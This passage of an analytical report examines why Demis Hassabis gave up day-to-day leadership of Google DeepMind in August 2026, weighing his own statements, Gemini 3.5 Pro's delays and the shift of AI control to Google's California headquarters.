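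Hassabis and Pichai also gave somewhat different reasons. Hassabis wanted time to think about AGI. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate its AI work and shape the future of AGI and science, and that the changes would "enable us to do both". So Pichai expected the handover to help speed Google up, while Hassabis used the word "accelerate" only about Isomorphic Labs. If Pichai thought the unit would move faster under Kavukcuoglu, he had his own reason to want the change. The passage of Kavukcuoglu's memo that Axios published gave no reason for the handover.

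Companies also let executives they have removed publish messages like these, so the wording is weak evidence. It is still some evidence, because Hassabis could have written that he and Pichai had agreed on a change, but he made a stronger claim that colleagues might have contradicted.

Albergotti's two sources are better evidence. They said that nobody had forced Hassabis out, and as people familiar with his thinking, they would probably know whether he felt pushed. They would not necessarily know what Pichai would have done if Hassabis had asked to stay.

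### How he had spent the previous year

The Financial Times reported that Hassabis had spent much of the past year on Isomorphic Labs and public speaking. Pichai also mentioned Hassabis's outside engagements, which supports the claim about speaking. In February 2026 Hassabis attended an AI summit in New Delhi and said on Fortune's podcast that humanity was approaching a "new golden era of discovery" (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a public event in London in April where he discussed a new biography of himself. Stanford's business school published an interview with him in June.

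Public speaking is part of the job for the head of a famous laboratory, so these appearances do not show that he had lost interest in running it. He may also have had time for them because his deputies had taken over Gemini. In that case, his schedule would show that he had less to do at Google DeepMind, but not whether he had wanted this.

He also said on a podcast in the spring that he and Pichai spoke "every day", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. This is some evidence that he had not already withdrawn. It also makes a sudden dismissal in August less likely, because the two had plenty of opportunities to discuss his future.

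Hassabis's wish for more "time and space" is believable. Ahmed reports that Hassabis works two shifts a day, one during normal hours and another from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m., when he works on side projects and new ideas. But Ahmed presents this as an example of Hassabis's drive, not as a complaint about his job.

It is less clear how much time he stood to gain, since he had already handed over much of Gemini. But a chief executive still has to answer for work he has delegated. In 2026 Hassabis had to answer for late models, the loss of senior researchers and Google's April contract with the Pentagon, over which several employees publicly said they had resigned, according to Axios. He may have wanted to be free of those problems as much as of the meetings. That is a guess, but it would explain why he might want to give up the title after delegating so much.

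### The friend's account

A friend told the Financial Times that Hassabis was relieved, and that he had kept his influence without having to move to the United States.

A friend is not a neutral witness, and would probably say the same thing about an executive who had just lost his job. People can also feel relieved when a long argument ends, even if they lost it. The claim about influence is generous too, since Kavukcuoglu now has the final say at Google DeepMind.

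The remark about moving is more informative. If Hassabis was glad to avoid a move, somebody may have suggested that running Gemini would eventually require one. Neither he nor Pichai mentioned such a requirement in August. The friend may only have meant that influence over Google's AI work is shifting to people in California.

If Google did make Hassabis choose between staying in London and running Gemini, he had good reasons to stay. He told the audience in April that he had wanted to show what Britain could do, and that DeepMind had found talented people there whom American companies were overlooking. He also said that the people making AI should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S.", because AI would affect the whole world.

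### Science before products

Hassabis has described his priorities in much the same way for years:

- In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls.
- In 2023 he called scientific discovery one of his personal passions in an interview about how Google planned to compete, published by Patel, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*.
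- In 2025 he told the American television programme 60 Minutes that his passion had always been understanding the world, according to a transcript reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.
- In April 2026 he said he had a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely "over the line" was much more important than the commercial race.
- In June 2026 he described a "North Star mission" that he had followed for more than 30 years, in the interview from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

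Others describe him the same way. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in his introduction to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that Hassabis's ultimate goal had always been to solve problems in science. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than 30 hours, told the April audience that scientific discovery was Hassabis's main motivation. Some former colleagues were less admiring. They told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind.

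The preference is real, but it doesn't show that he wanted to give up a chief executive's powers. Those powers had let him decide which science got staff and computers, and AlphaFold came out of a lab he ran. At Stanford he seemed to see management as more than a distraction from research. He described running companies as part of the experience he had put to use in his mission, and said his chess training shaped how he thought about business and planning.

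Hassabis's preference for science also cannot explain why he left in August 2026, because he has held it for decades, so something else must have changed. He already had that preference when he took charge of Google's main AI effort in 2023 and when he took over the Gemini app in October 2024, the month he won the Nobel Prize.

The job may have become less attractive to Hassabis. Albergotti interviewed him in June 2026, after Google had reorganised to release AI products faster, and found him uninterested in talking about successes such as NotebookLM and the Gemini chatbot. Albergotti published this impression only after the announcement, when it was easy to see significance in it.

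Google DeepMind's approach to science was also changing. In July it broke up its separate AlphaFold team, according to the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin's *Latest revelation: Hassabis also wanted to leave, but Google took fright* (2026). Over the previous year, most of the people who wrote the AlphaFold papers had moved to other projects, including Gemini, coding, enzyme design and nuclear fusion, and some had gone to Isomorphic Labs. Google DeepMind explained that it was moving from solving scientific problems one at a time to using general models like Gemini to speed up discovery. That would have made Isomorphic Labs a more natural home for the kind of work that won Hassabis his Nobel Prize. But he was still chief executive when the team was broken up, so he either approved of the change or could not prevent it, and Jiqizhixin does not report which.

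Hassabis also seems to have enjoyed parts of the job. Sen recalls that in January he joked about loving to manage "high-maintenance geniuses". Ahmed writes that Hassabis has said he likes nothing better than a commercial battle, and that he responded to ChatGPT by saying "This is war".

He had also fought hard for control. Ten people told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders tried to protect DeepMind from corporate interference after Google bought it, and he spent several years trying to spin it off or win it more independence. Someone with that history would not give up authority lightly. By 2026, though, he was running a large division of Google and no longer had much chance of getting the independent lab he had wanted, so he may have had less reason to keep the job.

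The best evidence that Hassabis chose the change is what he said in April, four months before the announcement, when he did not have to explain a change of job. His April remarks also help explain something that seems odd in his August message, that he would give up control of one of the labs most likely to build AGI if he thinks AGI is close. In April he said that Google was "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs, and that he wanted more international cooperation on safety. If the outcome depends mainly on agreements among labs and governments, working on those agreements could matter more than controlling the next release of Gemini. But other labs and governments may pay more attention to someone who can decide what Google builds.

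### What Hassabis said afterwards

Three days after the announcement, Hassabis posted about the change on LinkedIn, according to SynBioBeta's *Demis Hassabis Addresses Speculations Amid Transition at Google DeepMind*. He repeated much of his message to staff, including that he had worked towards AGI all his life and believed it was close. He described his new work as long-term AGI strategy and scientific breakthroughs, which is a little more specific than "the big picture". He was announcing a new job at the same company, though SynBioBeta calls the post a farewell of sorts. The quoted passages are consistent with his first explanation, but in them he does not say who proposed the role or whether he could have kept his old one.

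A rumour about his intentions was also spreading by then. Pathfounders, a newsletter, reported that industry sources believed he had meant to leave with Dean, and that Google's management feared losing both would hurt the share price. Jiqizhixin relays a version in which Google persuaded him to become chair so that he could leave gracefully later. SynBioBeta dates the rumour to six days after the announcement, but Jiqizhixin was already writing about it on 9 August and said it had appeared the previous evening. That is the same date as the LinkedIn post, so Hassabis may not have been responding to the rumour.

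If the rumour is true, Hassabis was even keener to go than he told his staff, and Google was trying to keep him. This would count against the idea that Pichai wanted him out of the company, though Pichai could still have wanted someone else to run Google DeepMind. But Pathfounders attributes the story to what unnamed people in the industry "believe", and does not say how they would know. Google has not commented on it. Pathfounders also predicted that Hassabis would leave within a year, but his leaving would not confirm the story, because an executive whom Google had sidelined might leave too.

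### Choosing among limited options

Suppose that Pichai told Hassabis in the past year or two that whoever ran Gemini had to work alongside the product teams in California. Hassabis could then have moved there, stayed in London and handed over daily control, or left Google. He might well have chosen to hand over control, and been happy about it.

In that case, Hassabis could truthfully have written that he had decided to hand over his duties, and Pichai that there had been long discussions. The friend could have been right that Hassabis was relieved, and Albergotti's sources that nobody forced him out. But Hassabis could not have kept doing his old job from London, so the account that he chose the change would be wrong on the most important point.

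There are some signs that his options had narrowed, including the friend's remark about avoiding a move. The Financial Times also reported, in a passage quoted by SynBioBeta, that senior executives were frustrated with his "lighter focus on commercial demands". A disagreement over coding may have narrowed his options too. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, argued on X that Google had to catch up in coding to be competitive, while Hassabis thought other research, such as world models, mattered more for his long-term goal. World models are AI systems that learn how an environment behaves and can predict what will happen in it. Shipper is an outsider, so this is only his reading of Hassabis's priorities.

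When Pichai promoted Kavukcuoglu, he had already given Google a way to run Gemini from California without moving Hassabis, and he could presumably have continued that arrangement. It may have ended because Hassabis wanted to leave or because Pichai wanted one person in charge.

By July 2026 Hassabis had a chief executive's formal powers but had left much of the management of Gemini to other people. Pichai might have been willing to let him stay "as before" on those terms but not to give him back the control he had in 2023. If so, the choice account would be right, because Hassabis could have kept his post, even though it was no longer worth as much to him.

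### Evidence that he could have stayed

The best evidence would be a record of what Pichai told Hassabis before they settled on the change. If Pichai offered to keep him as chief executive in London on the existing terms and Hassabis declined, he chose to leave that job. An email from the time would be more convincing than a recollection.

Proof that the new role was Hassabis's idea would strengthen the case that he chose it, but only somewhat, because people sometimes propose a change when they expect their boss to demand one. Knowing when Pichai first offered Kavukcuoglu the whole unit would be more useful. The case would be much stronger if Pichai made the offer only after Hassabis had asked to step back, but if he made it earlier, Hassabis may have been agreeing to a decision that Pichai had already made.

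Someone familiar with Pichai's thinking could also add more than another friend of Hassabis.

Pichai did not write in August that he had asked Hassabis to stay on as chief executive. Even if he had asked, he would have had reason to leave it out, because saying so would have made Kavukcuoglu look like a second choice on his first day in charge.

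## The case that late Gemini models cost him the post

Observers outside Google took the August changes as an indictment of the company's position in AI, Axios reported the next day. They argue that Google's leaders replaced Hassabis because they held him responsible for Gemini falling behind its rivals. The evidence that Gemini fell behind is strong. There is much less evidence that Google's leaders blamed Hassabis for it, and the press reports do not quote Pichai, or anyone speaking for him, giving this as the reason for the change.

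### How Gemini lost its lead

Google makes Gemini in several sizes. The Pro models are the flagships, while the Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper. Google kept releasing Flash models through the summer of 2026 but could not finish a new Pro:

- In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3. The Pro version was "arguably the best model in the world", in the view of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red".
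- In February 2026 Google followed it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*.
- In April Anthropic previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that Google DeepMind had to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources.
- On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, Google announced Gemini 3.5. It wrote that staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that it looked forward to releasing the model "next month", according to Search Engine Journal.
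- June passed without a release. Late that month Google changed Gemini's training data to improve its coding, and one person told Bloomberg that the results were disappointing.
- In mid-July Google missed another date. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule, mainly because of coding, according to Reuters.
- On 21 July Google released three smaller models. It wrote that partners were testing 3.5 Pro and that it would release the model widely "as soon as it's ready", in Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*.
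- On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis announced the change at the top of Google DeepMind.
- On 30 September Google unveiled Gemini 4. Gemini 3.5 Pro "never came out", writes Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*.

Google seems to have dropped 3.5 Pro because it was not much better than the cheap Flash models. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates that did not improve enough on Flash. Flash was improving quickly, so a Pro model that might have been good enough in June would have looked less impressive by August.

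Google's rankings fell as the wait went on. In late June its best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs, according to Fortune (2026). By early September Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tenth on the Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines several test results into one score.

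Tenth place somewhat overstates how far behind Google's researchers were, because their small model was competing against other companies' flagships. On DeepSWE, which tests whether an AI can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at a fifth of the cost. But that was a month after the reshuffle. When the reshuffle was announced, Albergotti put Google roughly six months behind the best models in coding.

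Coding had become the main commercial use of advanced AI. It also affected how fast a lab could improve its own models, since AI that writes good software can help build the next version. Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself. A lab that was weak at coding therefore risked falling further behind in everything else.

### Three missed deadlines and a two-month delay

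Nolan reports that 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, and Cai reports that Google delayed it by two months. These reports are compatible. Google promised the model for June and still had not released it in early August, and it could easily have missed three deadlines in those roughly two months.

Nolan names only two of the dates, June and mid-July. The third may have been an internal target that Google never announced. Android Authority says many people had expected Google to unveil the model at the May conference, but Google does not seem to have promised that, so calling May a missed deadline would be an exaggeration.

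Bloomberg described the model as "months behind", but when its report came out on 16 July, Google was only about two weeks past the end of June. Bloomberg's sources may have been counting from an earlier internal schedule.

During the two-month delay, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing better models, and Google could not say when it would catch up. The delay alone would have been a poor reason to replace the head of a laboratory.

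### Why the models were late

Insiders blamed a shortage of chips, quarrels among Gemini's leaders and the low priority Google had given to coding. Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among the project's many leaders had left too few resources for areas that turned out to be critical, such as coding.

The shortage affected Pro more than Flash. People told the Wall Street Journal that small models take less computing capacity to modify, so several research teams could try different approaches on Flash at the same time. Each change to a Pro model used more of the scarce capacity. This helps explain how Google could release four Flash models but no Pro model between May and early September.

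Google's own engineers, too, often hit capacity limits when they tried to use AI in their work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, and only some teams had permission to use Anthropic's Claude instead. Pichai told investors in July that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease the shortage.

Size and bureaucracy made matters worse. According to Android Authority's summary of the Bloomberg report, teams in Google Cloud, Google DeepMind, Android and other parts of the company were all building AI coding tools, and several layers of people had a say before Google could release a model. Four of Cai's sources said that bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models", which was true of Flash.

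One Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had "dropped the ball a little bit", and that its neglect of coding began in the summer of 2025, when it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. The engineer said that by the time a company notices such a mistake, months have passed and fixing it becomes political. An employee who had worked on training models gave much the same explanation for the neglect in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

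Google tried to fix this. From the start of 2026 it moved more researchers' time and computing power into coding, the Journal reported. By April it had a special coding team, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved, according to The Information. Google's spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan in August that the company still needed to improve in coding and in agentic work, where a model uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself.

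Axios also reported in July that low morale was contributing to the delays, after speaking to half a dozen current and former employees. Some blamed Google's contract with the Pentagon, and others the feeling of always being a step behind. One of Nolan's engineers described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Google disputed that morale was holding back its models. It is hard to say how much morale contributed, since falling behind was also one of the things lowering it.

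### The departures of Shazeer and Jumper

Shazeer moved to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic in the same week in June. Two other AlphaFold researchers in London, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were recruiting aggressively, staff were frustrated at being behind, and some hoped to get rich by joining a lab before it went public. Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay.

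The Fortune journalist who covered the departures in June had interviewed Jumper many times and did not think he moved mainly for money. The journalist concluded that Jumper probably saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, and that this was much worse news for Google than a move for money would have been.

Gemini's weakness in coding went back to the previous year, so the departures can't have caused it, though losing Shazeer may well have made it harder to fix. Jumper's exit probably did less damage to Gemini, but it was awkward for Hassabis because attracting outstanding scientists was supposed to be one of his main strengths.

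Google told Axios that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. These figures are reassuring about the workforce as a whole, but the loss of a few very senior people hardly affects them.

By the beginning of August, Pichai had a late flagship model, a poor position in coding and a run of prominent resignations. He was also under financial pressure, because Alphabet had just reported negative free cash flow for the first time since it went public in 2004. It had spent more cash than its business brought in. Any chief executive might consider changing a division's management in those circumstances, but that doesn't mean Pichai thought Hassabis was the cause.

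### Whether Google's leaders blamed Hassabis

The most direct evidence is the Financial Times report that senior executives were frustrated by how little attention Hassabis gave to commercial demands. An executive also told Albergotti that people at Google felt the change would speed up AI development. Neither report names the executives or shows that Pichai agreed with them, and people could expect faster progress under a new manager without blaming the old one for the delays.

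The complaint that Hassabis neglected the business is older than Gemini. The 2025 Reuters investigation into his record gave two main examples:

- Around 2019 he turned down a proposal from OpenAI for a joint venture on advanced AI, according to four people.
- He did not give priority to a DeepMind project to use AI in financial trading, according to four other people. The project had included early talks with the asset manager BlackRock, and DeepMind eventually disbanded it.

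Hassabis's allies at Google rejected the complaint, and Google told Reuters that its teams pursue many projects and constantly reassess which ones to continue.

These episodes are weak evidence about 2026. Both began years before the 2023 merger, when Pichai put Hassabis in charge of Google's main AI effort. Pichai later gave him the Gemini app too. If Google's leaders knew about his record, they did not think it disqualified him. The episodes also have little to do with coding. Hassabis may have helped the work Google later cared about most by dropping the trading system, which would have competed with Gemini for researchers.

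The complaint could still have become more serious as the cost of AI rose. Alphabet was planning to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to an article by CNBC's Arjun Kharpal in The Week's digest, and Kharpal saw the reshuffle as a move towards making money from AI. Google's leaders had tolerated an interest in distant scientific problems in 2019, but it may have seemed expensive by 2026.

Commentators went further than the reporting. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg wrote that people close to the London lab suspected "a fallout between the top brass", but she also wrote that it was unclear what had happened. In The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, the reporter Hayden Field said that Hassabis had never been interested in turning research into products. Her host wondered whether Google had made the wrong bet on world models, one of Hassabis's main interests. Neither reported that Google's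 leaders thought it had.

Two weeks before the handover, Alex Turner, the safety researcher who had resigned over Google's military contracts, told Axios that Hassabis lacked the consistent presence inside the company that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have. Turner had a separate dispute with Google, and he wasn't describing what executives thought. But his remark shows that doubts about Hassabis's leadership were already public, so they were not invented afterwards to explain the change.

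### The promotion of Kavukcuoglu

Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the whole unit, even though he was a more obvious person to hold responsible for the late models than Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu had overseen their development for more than a year and had worked on the team that was supposed to fix Gemini's coding. A source told Axios that he had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis.

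The dates make the argument against Hassabis look even weaker. Nolan's engineer traced the neglect of coding to the summer of 2025, when Kavukcuoglu was already chief AI architect and was becoming the central figure in Gemini's direction.

A chief executive is responsible for priorities and resources even when a deputy runs the most important project. Hassabis could decide how to divide Google DeepMind's staff and computing capacity between Gemini and other research. He could also settle disputes among Gemini's leaders, which Kavukcuoglu was less able to do when some of them were as senior as Dean. If coding lost out because those leaders couldn't agree, Hassabis shared the responsibility, even if he spent little time on Gemini himself.

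Pichai may also have thought that Kavukcuoglu was the right manager but had too little authority. M.G. Siegler, the technology writer who complained of "too many cooks", expected Kavukcuoglu to do better on his own. Kavukcuoglu could also claim some credit for Gemini 3, so Pichai had seen him succeed. One of Cai's sources said he had Brin's support.

This answers part of the objection, but much of the same reasoning applies to Pichai. As Google's chief executive, he oversaw both Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, which were competing for chips. Defending search against ChatGPT was a company-wide concern, and so was the bureaucracy that slowed releases. Hassabis could have pushed harder for coding, but he could not have removed all these obstacles by himself. Google's leaders could still have blamed him unfairly, even though they shared responsibility.

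The late models may have led to the change without anybody blaming Hassabis. One of Nolan's engineers said that Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganisation that moves computing power and changes priorities, and thought the trouble over Gemini might have sped up the shift of power. Pichai could have decided that Gemini needed one person in charge, with no chief executive between that person and himself, while still thinking well of Hassabis.

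The delays probably did not start the process. Albergotti's sources said the change had been at least a year in the making, which would mean it began by August 2025, before Gemini 3 came out and Google took the lead. The delays could still have affected the timing. If Pichai and Hassabis could have chosen any date, they might have waited eight weeks and announced the handover after Gemini 4. Dean's departure is another possible reason they did not wait.

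Axios noted that Google did not attribute the change to the delays, but that is not a denial. Google acknowledged to reporters that Gemini was weak in coding, and in the same week it gave the unit a new head whom it expected to move faster. It did not say whether the two were connected.

### Gemini 4 since the handover

After the reshuffle, SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's chances of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero", according to The Verge. Field disagreed, noting that Gemini 3 had been ahead only months before. Google reached the state of the art again less than three months after the forecast.

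In September Kavukcuoglu said at a public event that the new flagship was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google unveiled the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On Terminal-Bench, a test of long command-line tasks, it scored 57%, 53 points higher than 3.1 Pro.

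Some employees had found Argon disappointing in internal tests, Bloomberg reported on the day of the release. Google said the report was inaccurate.

Four weeks later Google took first place on the index with Gemini 4 Carbon, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports. Carbon led in reasoning, knowledge and science. It came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' separate ranking for coding agents, an area where Google had usually done badly. Only selected users could try Carbon at first.

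Google soon lost the lead. In mid-November it released Gemini 4 Neon to the public, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon but came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It roughly matched Anthropic's best models in coding, at about half the cost per task or less. Google is therefore close to the leaders again in coding, where it had been weakest.

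Google's latest work on Gemini began before the reshuffle, so it doesn't show that the reshuffle worked. Google announced on 21 July that it had begun pre-training Gemini 4, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Hassabis remained chief executive for another two weeks. The extra work on coding had started months earlier, and Kavukcuoglu was managing Gemini both before and after the handover.

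The faster pace of releases doesn't settle the matter either, because Google was already releasing Flash models quickly while Hassabis was in charge. Kavukcuoglu's new authority may have helped him finish Gemini 4 sooner or get more chips for it. Nobody outside Google can tell how the model would have turned out if Hassabis had stayed.

Gemini 4's results also cannot show why Pichai made the change, because he made it before he could know how the model would do. But they count against the harsher judgements of August, because the model put Google DeepMind back in first place, and work on it had started before Hassabis handed over the unit.

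## The case that Google took control from the London lab

The other version of the account that Hassabis was sidelined depends less on Gemini's delays. In this version, Google had been shifting control of DeepMind towards its California headquarters ever since it bought the lab, and it completed the shift in August 2026 by taking daily control from the founder in London. On this view, the transfer would have happened anyway, though late models may have affected its timing. The evidence that power moved is strong, but it is much less clear that Hassabis was still resisting by then.

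Three news organisations interviewed insiders about the change. The Financial Times spoke to a dozen people, including current and former staff, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, a short summary of the newspaper's report. Reuters had seven sources and Fortune had four. All were anonymous, so some may have talked to more than one of the three. The Financial Times' sources made the strongest claim, describing a "fundamental reordering" of the company's AI leadership that concentrated power in California.

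### The 2014 sale and the bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google in 2014 but tried to keep some control over how Google used their work. They obtained a promise that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024. For many years afterwards, the lab operated with a high degree of independence from Google's headquarters in California.

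The parent company could abandon a promise of this kind whenever it wanted, so the founders spent several years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Alphabet had ended the talks in late April. According to Singh's (2021) summary of the Journal's story, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, the founders' proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups.

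The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google answered that the plan made little sense after all the money it had put into the lab. Both positions were reasonable. Google was paying for the researchers and their computers, and few companies would keep funding a lab they could no longer direct.

The founders didn't get independent oversight either. Singh writes that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board could hardly protect the lab from Google, though it might catch a careless project.

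If the talks had succeeded and DeepMind had become a separate body with its own governing board, that board would probably have chosen its chief executive, and Pichai would have needed its agreement to replace Hassabis. Because the talks failed, there was no such board in 2026, and Pichai could change Hassabis's role whenever he wanted. This makes it possible that Hassabis was sidelined, but it doesn't show that Pichai used this power against Hassabis's wishes.

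### A larger lab with less independence

Two years after the talks ended, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis told staff that the change would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems safely. He may have meant it. He had lost the argument about independence, but he now had Brain's researchers and responsibility for Google's most important AI models.

Google kept moving teams to Hassabis for the next year or so. In 2024 it transferred its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. The Gemini app team followed in October. These transfers count against describing the years since 2014 as a steady defeat for him, because his part of the company was growing even as it became less separate.

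The growth also helps explain why the lab lost its independence. When Google's main products did not depend on DeepMind, Google could leave the lab alone in London. Once Search, the cloud business and the Gemini app all relied on the lab's models, their managers had good reason to want a say in what it built and when. They would have wanted this even if Gemini had been doing well.

Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in June 2025, months before Gemini 3 took the lead and about a year before Google missed its release date for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The shift towards California was therefore under way before the delays that supposedly led to Hassabis losing his post. On this point, the evidence that Google took control over a long period is better than the evidence that it punished him.

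### Gathering the leaders in Mountain View

After the merger, researchers continued to work on two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides of the Atlantic, according to a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits Times as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). London is eight hours ahead of Mountain View for most of the year, so the two offices share little of the working day.

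Google's solution was to bring many of Gemini's leaders together in Mountain View. Kavukcuoglu was the most important of them. Bloomberg dates his move to 2026, but Reuters and the Financial Times date it to 2025, which fits better with his promotion that summer. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important part of the AI coding work, also moved there from Britain.

One person with direct knowledge told Cai that some London leaders had less influence over Gemini's technical direction after Hassabis reduced his involvement and Kavukcuoglu moved. Employees told Nolan that they felt a "background pressure" of things moving to Mountain View, and that rumours of a big shift had circulated for months. Three days after reporting this, Nolan wrote in the newsletter *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) that several engineers feared for the "firewall" between the lab and the rest of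 Google now that Hassabis no longer ran the lab.

The person with direct knowledge gave two causes, which support different conclusions about whether Google took control. Google, or at least Pichai, was responsible for Kavukcuoglu's move to California. But Hassabis had begun to step back from Gemini in 2023, according to two of Cai's sources, and if he did so by choice, London lost influence partly because he stopped using his own.

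Bloomberg also mentions departures from the London office, which are weaker evidence. David Silver, a distinguished researcher, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Simon Bouton, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years and oversaw its operational staff, was planning to join CuspAI, a London start-up, according to one person. London has fewer senior people now, but Google didn't move these two to Mountain View. People leave every large AI lab for companies like these, and Google's California offices lost Dean and Ghemawat in the same summer.

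Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind before Google owned it, and he now runs an organisation that includes what used to be Google Brain, whose co-founder has left. The result is therefore not quite a victory for Google's old guard over DeepMind, and somebody at Brain could reasonably complain that DeepMind had won. But the person in charge now works in a different place and sees different people every day. Hassabis spent years trying to keep the lab separate from Google, while Kavukcuoglu became known in the rest of the company by working with its product teams.

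### Sergey Brin's part

According to OODA Loop's summary, Kavukcuoglu leads the development of Gemini from a desk next to Brin's.

Brin no longer has an executive title, but he returned to work on AI after the release of ChatGPT and has been involved in training the models. He called for more speed at the April 2026 town hall, and two people told Cai that in the months before the reshuffle he also told key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. He also pushed to put resources into coding and into AI that can improve itself.

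At an event for researchers and industry leaders in June, somebody asked Brin how he divided responsibilities with Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis. He said he was deeply involved in Gemini and worked closely with Kavukcuoglu. He said he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, and admitted that this could be disruptive. "But Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff," he said. In the passages that The Straits Times published, he described no role for Hassabis in running Gemini, although Hassabis was still chief executive.

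These remarks are good evidence because Brin made them in public, two months before anyone had to explain the August change. They fit the 2025 profile in which employees described Brin going to Kavukcuoglu for chips and transfers. If Brin could get resources reassigned by talking to Hassabis's deputy, Hassabis had already lost some control of his organisation. He may not have minded, since he had chosen to leave Gemini to other people.

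The claim that Brin wanted Hassabis out requires more inference. One of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing, which could mean that Brin pressed Pichai to promote him or only that Brin approved of the promotion. According to OODA Loop's summary, the Financial Times reported that the overhaul "cements" Brin's returning influence, but Brin could have gained from the overhaul without bringing it about. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent involvement or to make him available for an interview.

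Brin and Hassabis seemed to want different things. Brin was pushing staff to move as fast as possible towards AI that improves itself, while Hassabis had put safety ahead of the commercial race in his April remarks. Cai does not report that the two argued about this.

### Support teams and chips

The clearest structural change came on 6 August, the day after the announcement. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole unit that Google was moving several non-technical teams out of Google DeepMind and into its corporate reporting structure, two people told Cai. Other outlets had already reported that reorganisations were being prepared, so Google had probably planned the transfers before it announced Hassabis's new job.

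Cai does not name the teams. Researchers may not notice much at first, but the change matters because a lab with its own support staff can do many things without asking headquarters. When those staff report to someone elsewhere in Google, the lab's leader has to request their help, and they have to weigh that request against others.

Hassabis told the staff about the transfers himself, together with Kavukcuoglu. He may have agreed with them or felt obliged to present a decision he disliked, but he did not publicly distance himself from a change that made the lab he founded less separate. Cai writes that the meeting was meant to reassure staff but left some of them more worried about the lab's autonomy.

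Competition with Google Cloud for scarce AI chips also caused friction. A chip that serves a cloud customer earns money immediately, while one that trains Gemini may earn more later and one that runs a speculative research project may never earn anything. Any head of a research lab would struggle to win chips for research in a year when Alphabet was spending more cash than it brought in.

Cloud's leaders reportedly hoped that Kavukcuoglu would ease the tension, which gave a powerful part of the company a reason to welcome the change. But only one of Cai's sources described that hope, and Cai does not report that anyone in Cloud asked Pichai to replace Hassabis. The dispute is also weak evidence of a struggle between London and California, because Google DeepMind would have competed with Cloud for chips wherever its chief executive worked.

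### The responsibility team

Later in August, Google also decided to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs handles Google's lobbying and public policy.

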